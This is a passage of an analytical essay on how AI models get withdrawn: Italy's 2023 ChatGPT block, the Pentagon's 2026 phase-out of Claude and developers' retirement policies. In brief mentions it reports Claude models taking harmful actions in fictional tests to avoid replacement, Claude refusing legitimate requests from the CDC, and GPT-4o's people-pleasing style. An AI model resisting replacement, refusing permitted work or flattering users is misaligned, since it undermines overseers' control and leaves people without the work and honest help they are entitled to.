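The order's urgency drew immediate criticism. The lawyer Carlo Blengino, in a mailing-list message quoted by Benedetto (2023), pointed out that the order did not explain why the matter could not wait for the panel to meet. Wery (2023), in *ChatGPT interdit en Italie*, called the decision rushed and poorly reasoned, and thought it more effective at attracting attention than at making law.

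The critics were largely right to question the urgency. By 30 March the bug was ten days old and ChatGPT had been public for four months, with the same privacy notice problems and no age check throughout. The authority imposed the limit before sending its first list of questions on 4 April. Its best reason for hurrying was that children might be getting unsuitable answers. The bug mattered less than the announcement suggested, because none of the authority's later conditions for ChatGPT's return related to it.

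### Nine conditions and a return date

OpenAI offered to meet on Monday 3 April, the first working day after the block began, and its top managers spoke to the panel by video two days later. In letters on 6 and 7 April, it promised to cooperate and asked the authority to lift the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for the company, with the limit to end once OpenAI had met the first seven. The table groups some of the conditions together.

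| What the authority required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it trains models on personal data, shown before sign-up | 30 April | Published the notice and linked to it from the sign-up page |
| Ways for users and non-users to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added forms for people in Europe |
| A way to correct false personal information, or erase it if correction was impossible | 30 April | Offered erasure and kept studying correction |
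| A legal basis for training other than its contract with users | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest" |
| A question about age that would keep out minors | 30 April | Refused under-13s and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
| An information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | 15 May | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |
| A plan for proper age verification | 31 May | Sent a list of possible methods |
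| Age verification in operation | 30 September | Named a supplier on 29 September |

The authority said in a press release that the grounds for urgency would disappear once OpenAI had met the April conditions (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned the same day (Chan, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*, 2023). The authority welcomed "the steps forward made by OpenAI" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review*, 2023) but continued its investigation. By then the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, had set up a task force on ChatGPT (Privacy Laws & Business, *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*).

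These were real gains, and some reached people well beyond Italy. An author in Lisbon who had never used ChatGPT could now use a form to object to the use of her data. But the changes were mostly notices, forms and a question about age that a child could answer falsely. The conditions did not require OpenAI to retrain a model, and the authority could still reject the company's new legal basis for training later.

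OpenAI had more trouble meeting the remaining conditions. On 18 May the authority complained strongly that OpenAI had launched its media campaign without consulting it. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, but in June the authority found that the plans fell short of its expectations. For age checks, OpenAI suggested options such as Italy's public digital identity system and credit cards, and the authority replied that the company had to choose for itself. OpenAI chose Yoti, an outside firm that can estimate a user's age from a selfie or check it against an identity document.

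### The fine that a court annulled

The authority ended its investigation by fining OpenAI €15 million, a decision it adopted in November 2024 and announced that December. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 leak, had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data, had informed people badly and had no adequate age checks. It also penalised OpenAI for not carrying out the media campaign as ordered, and required a new six-month campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI* (2026), objected that it was far larger than the company's Italian revenue at the time.

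A judge in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The judge ruled that the Italian authority should have transferred the case to Ireland's regulator (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main EU office. Ireland's regulator formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the judge disagreed because the authority had not reached a final decision by then.

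The judge never decided whether OpenAI had broken privacy law, according to the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). In March 2023 no other EU country's regulator had taken charge of OpenAI, and the judge accepted that even the proceedings of January 2024 had begun lawfully. So the annulment doesn't make the original emergency order unlawful, but no court has endorsed the order's reasoning either. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only final enforcement decision of its kind in Europe, so its annulment leaves no such decision in force.

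As a foreign company, OpenAI had 60 days to ask a court to overturn the April conditions, but ChatGPT was back within 17 days. A developer in that position can usually regain its users faster by complying than by suing, so courts seldom review emergency orders.

### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

In January 2025, the authority used the same measure against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, limiting their processing of Italians' data after people had downloaded the chatbot millions of times within days (Garante Privacy, 2026). The companies were less cooperative than OpenAI and denied that the authority had jurisdiction over them.

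The 2023 order worked because OpenAI complied. OpenAI wanted Italian customers and was preparing to operate from inside the EU, having set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order. A company with no staff or assets in Europe has much less to lose by ignoring a regulator, and a fine would be hard to collect. The authority would then depend on others, such as app stores and internet providers, to keep the service out of Italy. Even with their help, it could not stop all use of a model like DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek publishes the weights and an Italian firm can run a copy on its own computers. Immediate suspension therefore works best against the companies most likely to respond to a warning.

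### What programmers did without ChatGPT

Three studies have used the Italian block to estimate ChatGPT's value to programmers. All three apply difference-in-differences to public GitHub records, comparing Italian programmers with those in countries that kept access. Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaces their earlier paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). The third study is *Beyond Code* (2025), by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues.

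| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the block studied | First two business days, then three more | First four workdays | All four weeks |
| Main measure | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of projects started, code changes and pull requests each week |
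| Overall effect | About −50% for users with an employer or other affiliation, at first | No significant change | −6.4% |
| Less experienced users | No separate headline estimate | About 10% more likely to be productive at first | −15.2% |

The estimated 50% fall in releases is large but uncertain. A release is a packaged version of a program that other people can install, and on an average day only 2.4% of the affiliated users published one. In the first two business days of the block, that rate fell by 1.2 percentage points among Italians relative to the comparison group. The sample had about 960 affiliated Italians, so roughly two dozen fewer of them published releases over the two days, counting each user once per day. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and neither did users without an affiliation.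 Developers can also postpone a release without doing less work.

The 2024 paper studied over four times as many users and found no overall fall in output. But it found that Italians became less likely to close an "issue" (a bug report or request on a project's to-do list). The daily chance of closing one fell by 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.42%, or by nearly a third. People with newer accounts produced more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they couldn't recognise, but say it may just have been a distraction.

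Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week and by 6.4% over the whole block, with the largest fall among the newest quarter of users. More experienced programmers had no significant fall, though those with mid-range experience took up fewer new programming languages. Output returned to normal after the block ended, except perhaps among the newest users, whose output was still about 8% lower.

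Bonabi and colleagues think Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 study ended too early to detect the damage. That can't be the main explanation for the different results, because Bonabi and colleagues' own estimate is largest in the first week, which includes the four workdays that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The choice of measure also seems to matter little. One study counts pieces of work and the other records only whether a person did any, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they count. The studies also differ in their comparison countries, their definitions of an inexperienced user and the number of earlier weeks they use as a baseline.

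The size of the estimated fall in output depends on the baseline. Italians were about 6% more productive seven and eight weeks before the block than in the week just before it, relative to the comparison group. These gaps are not statistically significant, but they are as large as the effect the study reports. Averaging its weekly estimates gives a fall of 6.4% against all eight earlier weeks but only about 4% against the last four. The weekly pattern is also odd, with output falling by 8% in the first week, almost recovering by the third and falling by 7% again in the fourth. The fourth week included Italy's holiday on Tuesday 25 April, and the study adjusts for public holidays but not for people who also took the Monday off.

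Taken together, the studies make it unlikely that the block halved Italian programmers' output, though a fall of a few per cent is plausible. It is still unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

### Getting round the block

Many Italians looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, so the user appears to be there. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale, according to the 2023 paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky. Use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that hides where people are connecting from, rose by about 9% over that week. The economists think releases fell for only two days because people spent that time finding a way around the block and then went back to work.

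Neither measure shows that the programmers in the sample were the people evading the block, although the timing is consistent with that. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers. Bonabi and colleagues try to avoid the problem of evasion by looking only at the first week, when they assume few people had a VPN yet. But search interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day, which suggests that this assumption is wrong.

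All these estimates understate the effect on people who lost ChatGPT, because the studies count everyone in Italy as having lost it, including people who evaded the block and the many programmers who had never used it. If one in five Italian programmers relied on ChatGPT and the rest were unaffected, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 32% for those who relied on it. None of the studies could identify the users, whereas Hua could identify at least some of the programmers who lost Fable 5 in 2026.

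Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere, so those programmers could not have used a VPN to reach it. Determined users can get around a national block, but it then protects them less. OpenAI went on processing the data of any Italian who connected through another country. It also kept running models trained on Italians' data for the rest of the world, so a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a person in Milan and get a false answer. The block therefore put pressure on OpenAI more effectively than it protected the people it was meant to protect.

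### Can a 2023 chatbot tell us about today's models?

Since 2023, AI models have become more capable, people have built them more deeply into their work, and more substitutes have become available. In 2023, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and programmers typically copied its answers into their code by hand. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong. Current models complete long software tasks by themselves, so the finding that beginners did better without AI probably no longer holds.

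The studies also differ on what Italians could have used instead of ChatGPT. The 2024 paper lists Claude and Google's Bard as available alternatives. Bonabi and colleagues reply that Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024, and they are probably right, because they give dated sources. According to both studies, programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as they type. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in other projects. They treat the two results as similar, and the difference is well within the margin of error, but a smaller drop in the Copilot-supported languages is what one would expect if Copilot had partly replaced ChatGPT.

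Someone who loses a model today can usually switch to a close competitor within minutes, which should make a block on one company less disruptive than it was in 2023. But a business may now run customer service or accounting software on that model, and moving those systems to another model takes longer. The Italian figures don't show which of these changes matters more, because they measure the first weeks without a new and often unreliable assistant.

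### Would a dated warning have been enough?

The authority's sudden order arguably worked better than its ordinary procedure. OpenAI's managers were on a call with the authority within a week, and the company changed its service within a month. The ordinary investigation did not produce a fine until late 2024, and OpenAI had the fine annulled.

Events after ChatGPT's return also give the authority some support. OpenAI met the conditions for restoring access in Italy two days early. Once access was restored, it handled the conditions with later deadlines less well, even though the authority had reserved the right to act again. However, the later tasks were harder. OpenAI could publish a privacy notice on its own, but it needed the authority's agreement for a national media campaign, and the whole industry had yet to solve reliable age verification.

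The authority never tried a warning, so nobody can be sure how OpenAI would have reacted to one. If on 30 March it had sent OpenAI the seven April conditions with a deadline of 30 April, and publicly threatened to suspend ChatGPT if the company missed it, OpenAI would have had a month for work that in fact took 17 days. The changes cost little compared with losing a large European market, and OpenAI was about to need good relations with European regulators. It would probably have made most of the changes on time, and Italians would have kept ChatGPT in the meantime.

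There are two good objections to waiting. OpenAI might not have found a threat credible, since the regulator had never suspended a chatbot, and the company had spent four months on the market without making these changes unprompted. Waiting would also have let OpenAI collect another month of Italians' conversations, and data is hard to remove from a model after training. The second objection applies only to what people typed into ChatGPT, since the block did nothing about the data OpenAI had already gathered from the internet. The authority could have dealt with its most urgent concern by demanding that OpenAI start asking users their age within a few days.

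Even if the authority was right to suspend ChatGPT at once, it could have shortened the suspension. It took 12 days to give OpenAI a list of the changes it required to lift the block. If it had sent that list with the order, OpenAI could have started work on 31 March, and ChatGPT might have returned in mid-April with the same changes.

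## The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a warning with a deadline only three days away. Italy's data protection authority had restricted ChatGPT without first giving such a warning. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

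On 24 February Hegseth told Dario Amodei to accept the department's terms by 5 pm on 27 February. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might let someone tamper with government systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### Two posts, two letters and a memo

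President Trump and Hegseth announced the ban in separate social media posts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces both. At 3:47 pm on 27 February, Trump told "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, but allowed a "Six Month phase out period for Agencies like the Department of War". About an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He said Anthropic would keep serving the department for "no more than six months", but barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with the company, effective immediately.

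The formal letters Anthropic received on 4 March relied on two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code concerns sabotage of national security systems by an "adversary". Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers a wider range of technology. Both designations took effect immediately, which shut Anthropic out of new defence work.

A memo from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set the timetable for removing Claude from existing systems. The district court dates the memo 5 March, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) date it 6 March. The department had to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to the appeals court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit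 Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Counted from 6 March, the 180 days ended on 2 September, six days after the end of a six-month period counted from the posts.

| Who | What they had to stop | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | All use of Anthropic's technology | Immediately, with a possible six-month exception for existing users |
| Defense Department | Use on all its systems and networks | 180 days |
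| Defence contractors, under Hegseth's post | All business with Anthropic | Immediately |
| Defence contractors, under the memo | Use in work on department contracts | 180 days |

The exception in Trump's post was vague enough to cover a civilian agency that used Claude every day, but most agencies didn't wait to find out whether it applied to them. Within hours, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it. The Treasury announced on 2 March that it was ending all use. The same day, the health department, which had said it would disable Claude, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which they would normally do before a shutdown.

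Contractors had less than the full 180 days to comply. Reuters' *Pentagon Opens Door to Anthropic Use Beyond 6-Month Phaseout* (2026) reports that contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, whose deadline for certifying compliance stayed the same. A company notified on the last day had 150 days left. Some parts of the department also set their own deadlines. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026).

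### Why the department couldn't switch at once

In March, Anthropic was the only company with an AI model, Claude, running on the Pentagon's classified systems, and CBS News' sources said the military was using it in the war with Iran. Under the memo, officials were to remove Claude from the most critical systems first, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Davies could grant exemptions where a mission depended on Claude and had "no viable alternative".

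The Pentagon and its contractors had to remove Claude themselves. Once the department installed a model on its own systems, Anthropic could not see how people used it, change it or shut it down the way it shut down Fable 5 in June. The department and its contractors first had to find every place where they had built Claude in. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, told Reuters that companies might struggle even to confirm that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. He expected a "flurry of waiver requests".

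A replacement also had to pass tests. Before approving a new Claude model, the department and its cloud suppliers gave it prompts resembling real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic's security clearance had taken 18 months. OpenAI signed a deal for classified work within hours of the February posts, but the work still had to be moved. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration and the first wide deployments of models adapted for the military.

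By then the 180 days had passed. The department was working to a deadline of 30 September, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. In October a spokesperson said the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Six months was therefore a fairly realistic estimate of how long the phase-out would take, though people might have worked faster under a tighter deadline.

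### Damage before the deadline

Hegseth's post did harm within days because its scope was unclear. Read literally, it barred a company that supplied boots to the Army from using Claude to write its advertisements. A law firm memo of 2 March, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), noted that neither post cited any legal authority. The formal letters were narrower, and the government later conceded in court that no statute let Hegseth ban all business with Anthropic. But by late August he had still not withdrawn that part of the post.

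More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't a defence agency. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Industry Trade Associations (2026) described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". They said their members had no clear guidance on what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

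Anthropic also lost government business directly. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic sues to scrap Trump administration’s Claude ban* (2026) reports that GSA cancelled a contract that gave several agencies access to Claude. Anthropic says Hegseth also cancelled a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's best-known figure, "hundreds of millions of dollars" at risk in the near term, refers to contracts with private customers. Anthropic later told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

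Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a judge for help. It also gained some customers from the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes "unprecedented demand" from consumers who supported its stand. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring as evidence that the label had done little harm. But a court had blocked most of the measures by then, so the growth doesn't show how much harm they would have done if they had stayed in force. For the same reason, the actual loss was probably well below the forecast.

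### What each side feared

Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company disapproved. In his view, Anthropic wanted a veto over operations and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, makes a similar argument about accountability, quoting Joel Thayer as saying that a supplier can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

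Anthropic said it didn't want to control military operations. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It also argued that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the contract and tampered with the system later.

Michael's main fear was unfounded. Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, and the government stopped claiming otherwise, arguing instead that the company might tamper with a future version before delivery. Rita Lin, the judge in the California case, observed that many software suppliers could do that.

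The government's better argument is that soldiers could die if a model's training makes it refuse a lawful order in combat, even if its developer meant no harm. But the incidents offered as evidence were minor. The ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned one military operation, but Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection to the operation.

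Still, a buyer doesn't need proof of danger to choose another supplier, and Anthropic accepts that the department may do so. The company objects to the label and to the attempt to make everyone else stop using Claude too.

### Two lawsuits with opposite results

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March because challenges to a section 4713 designation go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case, before Lin, covered the two posts and the section 3252 designation.

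| Date | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Temporarily blocks both posts and the section 3252 designation | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the section 4713 designation but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Rules mostly for Anthropic and makes the block permanent | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| Early December | Permanent block in force | Designation in force, with no sign of a decision on rehearing |

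Lin's March injunction restored the situation that existed before the posts. It did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers. In April the D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm while it waited. But the judges gave more weight to the war than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

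In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, had denied the company a hearing before acting, and had misused section 3252. The D.C. Circuit applied a different statute, section 4713. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", but section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, and the majority held that this requires no bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have required malice under section 4713 as well. Unlike Lin, the majority thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

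As a result, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but the government can't enforce the wider ban. Lawyers still give contractors different advice. Mondaq's summary says contractors need not remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, while the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recommends treating the designation as a requirement already in effect.

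Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

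The phase-out gave the courts time they did not have in June, when the export order took effect immediately and ended before any judge ruled on it. Lin blocked the wider ban 27 days after the posts, more than five months before the department's removal deadline. The D.C. Circuit heard full arguments in May, while the department was still using Claude.

But the delay helped less than those dates suggest. Civilian agencies had already cut Claude off, so Lin could only undo that harm. Even on a faster schedule, the D.C. Circuit ruled after the 180 days had ended and five days before the revised deadline. Even if Anthropic had won, most of its classified work would probably have gone to competitors.

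### If the threat was real, why wait six months?

Two lawyers, Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein, raised this objection soon after the posts. They wrote that the government could not call Anthropic an acute threat and also say "it's perfectly safe to keep using the vendor for half a year" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*).

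A serious threat does not always require an immediate ban, and the objection is too strong if it assumes otherwise. Removing a tool from a military at war is also dangerous, and a commander may reasonably accept a small risk of sabotage for six months to avoid a large risk of disruption now. The government's later argument, about tampering with future versions, fits a phase-out quite well because the department had already tested the installed models, which could not change by themselves, and could refuse new ones while it looked for a replacement.

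Hegseth's decision to skip the hearing is much harder to defend. Section 4713 normally requires the department to tell a company the grounds for a designation and give it 30 days to reply, but Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security needs. Yet the department had known about Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year, and on 4 March, the day the letters arrived, Michael e-mailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also cites news reports that by April the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos Preview.

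The D.C. Circuit majority decided that skipping the hearing was a harmless error. Lin reached the opposite conclusion about similar failures under section 3252, because better information might have changed Hegseth's mind. Lin's view is more persuasive, since Anthropic could have written a single letter to correct Michael's mistake about the company's access to installed models. The department could have stopped buying new versions of Claude, given Anthropic its 30 days to reply, and prepared the replacement in the meantime.

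## When developers withdraw their own models

Governments seldom force a model offline, but developers often retire their own. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page for API customers lists more than 40 model versions whose shutdown the company announced between March and July 2026. Shutdowns usually affect programmers, who switch to a newer version. GPT-4o was different because many people who talked to it in ChatGPT didn't want the newer model.

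### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, giving users no notice period. So many paying customers objected that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

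On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February. Organisations kept it for longer in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the date for custom GPTs. API customers had separate dates.

| Who used GPT-4o | Announcement | Loss of access | Notice |
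|---|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT users | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| Paying ChatGPT users, after its return | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, in custom GPTs | 29 January 2026 | 3 April 2026 | 64 days at most |
| API customers using the version that matched ChatGPT | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API customers using the May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
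| API customers using the two later versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The people with the strongest personal attachment to GPT-4o therefore got the shortest notice. ChatGPT users could have paid for API access and kept talking to a version of GPT-4o for another eleven months, but few people outside software know how to do that.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the percentage includes people on the free plan, it understates demand, because they couldn't choose the model.

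Users had told OpenAI they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. A new model's higher score on a mathematics test doesn't address either concern. OpenAI says the complaints shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier tone, and that it retired GPT-4o only once those changes were in place.

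Some of what users missed may not have been good for them. The Decoder describes GPT-4o's style as complacent and people-pleasing. A novelist who wants honest criticism is worse off with a model that praises every chapter, even if she enjoys the conversation more. Research on attachment also doesn't establish how common or serious the loss was. For instance, the study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o covers only users who took part, so it can explain what they valued but not how many others felt the same.

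### What the companies promise in writing

The three largest American developers publish retirement rules for API customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months; three for specialised and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days | "Advance notice", with no number of days |
| Dates known before the announcement | None listed | Earliest retirement date, a year after launch | Earliest shutdown date, for some models |
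| Stated exception | Safety or compliance | None | None |
| Requests after the date | They fail | They fail | Google often sends them to a newer model |
| Access to old models | Some customers can pay for dedicated capacity | Anthropic keeps the weights and still offers one retired model | No commitment listed |

None of these minimums covers people who use the chat apps. OpenAI told ChatGPT users only that it would "always be clear about what's changing and when".

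A company can also shorten the minimum notice it promises. In 2024 Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice for most models and guaranteed each new one for at least a year. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for the models it retired in July 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. But it still publishes an earliest retirement date when it launches a model. A customer who started using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 could expect at least a year of access and got fourteen months.

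OpenAI has the longest written minimum notice period but has not always kept to it. It promises six months' notice for generally available models, yet in October 2026 it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It cited no safety or compliance problem, and neither model is a preview or an obvious specialised variant. In August, OpenAI also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if a safety or compliance problem forced an early retirement. By November, it had removed that sentence from its page and moved image models to the group that gets three months' notice.

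Long notice also helps customers less when the replacement is soon retired too. When OpenAI retired its DALL·E image models on 12 May 2026, it recommended three successors, including the cheap gpt-image-1-mini. Three weeks later it announced that gpt-image-1-mini would also be retired, and recommended gpt-image-2. In November it announced the retirement of gpt-image-2. A customer who chose the cheapest recommended model each time would have to migrate three times between May 2026 and February 2027.

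Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists only the earliest possible retirement dates, and the company promises to give exact dates later, so notice periods have varied widely. Google gave over three months' notice for its Gemini 2.0 Flash models but only 15 days for some Veo video models. On 8 October 2026, it announced that it was retiring Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model released eight weeks earlier, and immediately began sending requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

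On 18 September, Google closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users but told existing users that the models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. About six weeks later, on 2 November, it announced the retirement of two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and on 1 December it began redirecting requests for them, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements. For months, Google had listed 16 October as the earliest possible retirement date, so careful customers had some warning, but those who believed the September message had reason to stop preparing.

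Customers who can't cope with frequent changes can also sometimes keep a model longer by using it through a cloud company, though not always the model they want. Microsoft sets the retirement date of the generally available OpenAI models it hosts at 18 months after launch, but reserves the right to retire them in an emergency for security or compliance problems. In September 2026 Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that the retirement of one image model had been postponed from October 2026 to March 2027.

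### Keeping the old models

Developers can retire a model without deleting it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that some users prefer a particular model, and another was that researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Some Claude models had also taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Anthropic's most speculative reason was that models might have interests of their own that retirement affects.

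Storing a retired model's weights doesn't by itself give users access to the model. Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to API users (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of it, and did not promise to do the same for other models.

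### Moving a business to a new model

Take a hypothetical insurer that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to read claims and sort them for its staff. It learns on Monday 2 November 2026 that Google will send its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Changing the model's name in the code takes a minute, but Google lists several other changes that can break a program:

- The old model let programmers cap the number of tokens it spent on reasoning. The new one offers a choice of levels instead.
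- Settings that control how random the answers are no longer exist.
- Programmers can no longer write the first words of the model's answer for it, a common trick for forcing a fixed format.
- When the model asks the insurer's software to do something, such as look up a policy, the software has to send back a "thought signature" with the result, and Google now checks it.

The insurer must then check whether the new model sorts claims as well as the old one did. OpenAI advises its customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost. The durations below are invented but reasonable. They assume a person spends six minutes on each of 400 past claims, or 40 hours in total.

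| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Find every program that uses the model, including software from suppliers | 2 |
| Change the code | 3 |
| Run 400 past claims through both models and compare the answers | 5 |
| Rewrite the instructions to the model and repeat the comparison | 5 |
| Try the new version on a few live claims and get approval | 5 |
| Total | 20 |

There are 21 working days before 1 December, so the insurer finishes with one day to spare if somebody reads the notice the day it arrives. With OpenAI's six months' notice, it could wait for a quiet period. A hobbyist with one small program might finish in an afternoon, while a hospital that needs a formal safety review might take far longer than the insurer.

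If the insurer misses the date, its tool may keep running. Some requests fail because of the changed settings, but others go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, are billed at the new model's price and return answers that nobody has checked. Google's approach spares customers a sudden outage, which is an advantage for simple uses. For claims decisions, an error message might be safer because staff would notice it.

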